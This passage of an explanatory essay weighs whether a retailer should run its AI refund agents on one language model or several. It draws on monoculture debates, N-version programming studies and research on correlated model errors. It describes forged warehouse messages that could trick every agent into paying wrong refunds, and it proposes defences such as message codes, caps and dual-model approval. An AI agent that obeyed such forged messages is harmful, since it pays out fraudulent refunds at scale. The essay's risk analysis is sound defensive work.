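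Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, replied in *Monoculture*, a printed exchange with Geer, that "diversity has a cost". Companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company that used several systems would have to rewrite its own applications for each one and manage a more complex network. Aucsmith pointed out that airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just because a design defect could ground one of them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an airline that flew only the Boeing 737 MAX would have had to stop flying when regulators grounded it in 2019.

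Others doubted that a company could get enough variety to matter. Bradner (2004) accepted that with ten unrelated operating systems, an attack on one would put only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. The retailer is in a similar position, since three providers supply the models behind most deployments. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) added that staff who had monitored one system for weaknesses would have to monitor two.

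Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, later listed flaws in its argument. In his Schneier on Security essay *Software Monoculture*, he argues that experts can make one system far more secure than less expert staff can make two. He also argues that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so adding a second system gives attackers another way in.

Much of this disagreement comes from considering different kinds of harm. Schneier is right when an attacker needs only one machine to steal the customer database, because a second system makes the theft more likely. But when the harm grows with the number of machines affected, as with wrong refunds, a second system can limit the damage on the worst day, even though it makes days with some damage more likely.

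### Variety within one product

Microsoft later found a way to add some variety without a second operating system. Naraine (2006) reports in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that the company announced "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista in March 2006, and that Geer felt "total vindication" at the company's direction.

The main technique was address randomisation. Many exploits work by making a program jump to code at a known place in memory. If every computer keeps that code in the same place, one exploit works on all of them. Vista instead picked one of 256 positions when the computer started. An exploit written for one position would work on about 39 of 10,000 computers and probably crash a program on the others, and the crashes might alert someone to the attack.

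*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a monoculture combined with automatic variety of this kind is a sensible defence. Users still buy, learn and update one product. But randomised addresses don't stop an attack that doesn't depend on addresses, such as an email that persuades someone to type in a password.

A forged warehouse message is closer to that email. It works because of its content, so moving the model's weights around in memory wouldn't change how the model interprets it. The retailer could give each agent differently worded instructions, but the agents would still share the same model's tendencies. The warehouse system could make better use of randomness by attaching a different secret code to every genuine message. Ordinary software can then discard any message without the right code before it reaches an agent. A fraudster who copies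 a sentence from a forum won't have the code for his own ticket.

### Two models on 5,000 agents each

To see what a second model would add, take the fleet in which every failure comes from a shared fault. All 10,000 refund agents fail on the same one day in 1,000, and the retailer loses $5 million. Now suppose the retailer moves 5,000 of them to a second model, which fails just as often but has entirely separate faults:

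chance that exactly one model fails on a given day = 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.002

chance that both fail on the same day = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The usual bad day now costs $2.5 million instead of $5 million, but it comes twice as often. The $5 million day almost disappears.

Next, suppose that half of each model's failures come from faults common to both. Those faults alone make both models fail on one day in 2,000:

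| Fleet | Days with a $5 million loss | Days with a $2.5 million loss | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | One in 1,000 | None | $5,000 |
| Two models with separate faults | One in a million | One in 500 | $5,000 |
| Two models with half their faults in common | One in 2,000 | One in 1,000 | $5,000 |

The second model doesn't change the average loss, and the one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the models having separate faults. If 1% of each model's failures come from faults the two models share, the $5 million day comes about once in 91,000 days, which is 11 times as often as with separate faults. Adding more models doesn't reduce the risk from faults they all share. With ten models running 1,000 agents each, a fault common to all ten still costs $5 million.

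The retailer also could not confirm the figure by waiting, because a million days is about 2,700 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made this point about critical software at NASA. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when failure rates are very low.

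Whether smaller but more frequent losses are an improvement depends on how large a loss the retailer can afford. If refunds and wages come from the $2 million account, a loss of either $2.5 million or $5 million would empty it. Using two models with separate faults would then double the number of days on which the staff go unpaid. With three models, a failure of one alone would cost about $1.7 million, which the account could cover.

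If a fleet limit stops all refunds through the payment system at $400,000, the retailer can lose that much on one day in 1,000 with one model, but on one day in 500 with two. To bring the average loss back down, it would have to give each of the two models its own limit of $200,000. With a fleet limit, the main advantage of a second model is that half the agents can keep working when the retailer has to halt the other half.

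### Evidence from programs written separately

The two-model calculation depends on the share of faults that both models have in common. Nobody has measured this share for refund agents, but researchers have studied similar questions since the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the majority decides the output. If the programs fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

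Knight and Leveson tested this in the experiment that Ghanem cites, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

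Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. They also warned that their result might not apply to other programs.

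*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. The study used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points. When two programs written with different tools both had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs. This figure is close to the half in the table, but it excludes the many pairs in which at least one program never failed.

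Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Voting couldn't remove faults shared by most of a group, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. A second or third model would therefore protect the retailer well against a fault that only one of them has, but poorly against the forged message that fools them all.

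Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs drawn from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, compared with only 24% for five programs from the same model. Asking a model for its answers in different ways made almost no difference, which suggests that a retailer may gain little variety by rewording its agents' instructions.

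No combination in the study beat the best single model. The strongest pair scored 0.97 for reliability, while GPT-OSS, one of its members, scored 0.98 alone. The problems were short programming exercises, and the study left out the largest models. Nogueira and colleagues argue that models' errors should be even less independent on real software, since its requirements are often ambiguous. The same could be true of refunds. If the policy allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the days run from the order or the delivery, two models may well make the same wrong guess. Clarifying the policy would fix the error in both models.

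### Evidence from different language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied mistakes on a much larger scale. One dataset has answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

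Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, but buying from another company didn't guarantee much variety. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When the retailer tests a second model, it should check how often both models give the same wrong answer, because it may be paying for two nearly identical models.

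The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as the share of common faults in the two-model calculation, because the retailer needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. A refund agent has only two main choices, so two agents that both decide wrongly about a forged claim will always make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, which fits what Ross and colleagues found among model traders. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures and weaker ones tended to make the same simple errors. The studies measured different things, so both results may be right. A retailer can't assume that the two best models on the market will be unusually alike or unusually different.

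Shared training data is one likely reason models have the same faults. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied when several models can learn from one dataset without all making the same mistakes. Suppose one return in 1,000 involves an unusual courier receipt, and a developer trains several models on the same 1,000 returns. There is a 37% chance that none of those returns includes such a receipt, in which case none of the models can learn about it, however many the developer trains. If five models each learned from a separate set of 1,000 returns, the chance that all five sets lacked such a receipt would be only 0.7%.

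Training models on another model's outputs, as in distillation, can make them more alike in a similar way. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes a measure of this for a pool of models:

systemic robustness = fewest inputs that together make a chosen share of the pool fail ÷ number of models

Suppose the retailer is considering four models. If one forged message fools all four, the measure is 1/4. If fooling each model takes a different message, the retailer's opponents need four messages and the measure is 1. Each model could be just as easy to fool in both cases, so testing the models separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

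In a pool of eight language models from five developers, it took an average of 5.4 inputs to make every model fail. The average fell to 4.1 after the models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied pool of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

Part of this decline may have occurred because the extra training made each model weaker. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the systemic measure fell by 15%, so individual weakness doesn't seem to explain all of it. The search could also have missed inputs that work on more models, in which case the true numbers are lower. Before paying for a second model, the retailer should ask both suppliers whether their models learned from the same teacher.

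### How much correlation is too much

All these studies compare the number of failures the models share with a baseline, the number the researchers would expect if the models were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can decide the result. Its main example is question difficulty.

Suppose 90% of tickets are easy and 10% are hard. Each of two models gets 1% of the easy tickets and 50% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 5.9% overall, and their errors on any particular ticket are independent. Multiplying the two overall error rates gives an estimate that both models will be wrong on 0.35% of tickets. Both are actually wrong on 2.5%, about seven times as many, only because the same tickets are hard for both models.

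Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two sources Kim and colleagues had used and added question difficulty to the baseline. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so questions in a blind spot shared by all the models would look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation shrank to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. The data therefore can't show whether the models share habits or the questions are just hard.

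If both models wrongly pay 2.5% of tickets, the retailer loses the same amount of money whatever the explanation. Knight and Leveson similarly said that what counts in operation is that their programs fail together, whatever the reason.

The best remedy depends on why the models fail together. If two models fail because the tickets are hard, a third will probably fail on them too, and the retailer should instead get more evidence, such as a photograph of the returned parcel. If they fail because both learned from the same teacher, a model with a different history might help. An engineer can give a sample of the tickets to experienced staff, and if the staff make the same mistakes, the tickets are probably the problem.

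### The case for a single model

When all 10,000 agents run on one model, a single repair can reach them all. Engineers using two models have to test any new wording on each, and it may help one and harm the other, as the strictest instructions did in Kouremetis's hacking exercises.

A large fleet of one model can also reveal a rare fault sooner. Suppose the fleet handles 500,000 tickets a day, one ticket in a million triggers a wrong refund, and an accountant notices the pattern after ten of them. That takes about 20 days. If the retailer splits the tickets evenly between two models, finding the first model's fault takes 40 days. If the second model has a different fault that is just as rare, the retailer pays 20 wrong refunds before it knows about both. This advantage applies to faults that cause occasional errors over time. When a message from a forum reaches every agent in an afternoon,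 more copies mainly mean larger losses before anyone reacts.

The third reason is quality. The retailer will presumably choose the best model it can find, so a second model is likely to be worse. If the second model fails on two days in 1,000 instead of one, moving half the agents to it raises the average loss from $5,000 to $7,500 a day, or by about $900,000 a year. Differences between models can be much larger than this, as with Gray Swan's cheating rates, and no benefit from variety would justify running half the fleet on the worst of those models.

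Using two models also splits the testing effort. Without more money for tests, a team that can try 5,000 triggers in a month can try only 2,500 on each model. This is Schneier's argument about experts and operating systems. It is strongest for a small retailer with few engineers. A large bank could test both models properly and may have more to lose on its worst day.

### The same argument about hiring

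Economists and philosophers have a separate debate about monoculture in decisions about people. It began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. According to Cohen and colleagues, the paper shows that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less accurate judgements would.

If two firms hire one after the other using the same ranking, the second firm takes the next person on a list with the same mistakes in it. If the second firm made its own judgement, it might notice someone the ranking had underrated. Each firm may still prefer the ranking because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgement.

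Critics of monoculture also often complain that one algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated this with language models ranking real CVs, assuming that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

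Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that this complaint mostly fails. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he is partly reassessing a debate he helped start. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may get the next job, because the top candidate is no longer available.

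They take the loss of independent judgement more seriously. One reply is that a firm could combine many algorithms into one and keep most of the benefit, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one ranking. They conclude that none of the objections is decisive against monoculture in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds that in one model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

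These arguments are less reassuring for the retailer than they might seem. They depend on a fixed number of jobs, so that a mistake about one candidate creates an opening for another, but nothing similar offsets a wrong refund. An applicant who learns to trick a ranking used by every firm can still take only one job, while a fraudster who learns to trick the refund agents can collect from one after another until each reaches its cap. The point about finding problems in a single system still applies, since it is close to the argument for having one model to test and repair.

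### Two models for the same refund

The retailer can also keep all 10,000 agents on the better model and have the payment system send money only when a second model approves the claim as well. If half of each model's faults are common to both, a $5 million loss again occurs once in 2,000 days, but the $2.5 million losses disappear because a fault in only one model no longer produces a payment. The average loss falls from $5,000 a day to $2,500, a reduction that dividing the fleet never achieves.

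*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the weaker ones could outvote the best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. By contrast with a majority vote, a rule that acted only when all 15 agreed would therefore have acted wrongly on at most 1.6% of the questions, and would have left every disagreement for a person to settle.

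The retailer may be able to do that. It pays about 5,000 refunds a day, so the second model has to read only those claims, not all 500,000 tickets. If the two models disagree on a tenth of them, 500 claims go to accountants, who can review 1,000 a day. A second model doesn't stop a forged message that fools both models or a fault in the payment system, so the retailer still needs the caps and the fleet limit.

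The drawback is that refunds now need both models to be running. If each supplier has an outage on one day in 100, a divided fleet has half its agents stopped on about one day in 50, while a fleet that needs both models' approval has all refunds stopped on those days. To keep small payments going during an outage, the retailer could let the working model approve refunds of up to $20 by itself. If it also lowered every agent's daily cap to $20, the possible loss during an outage would be limited to $200,000 a day.
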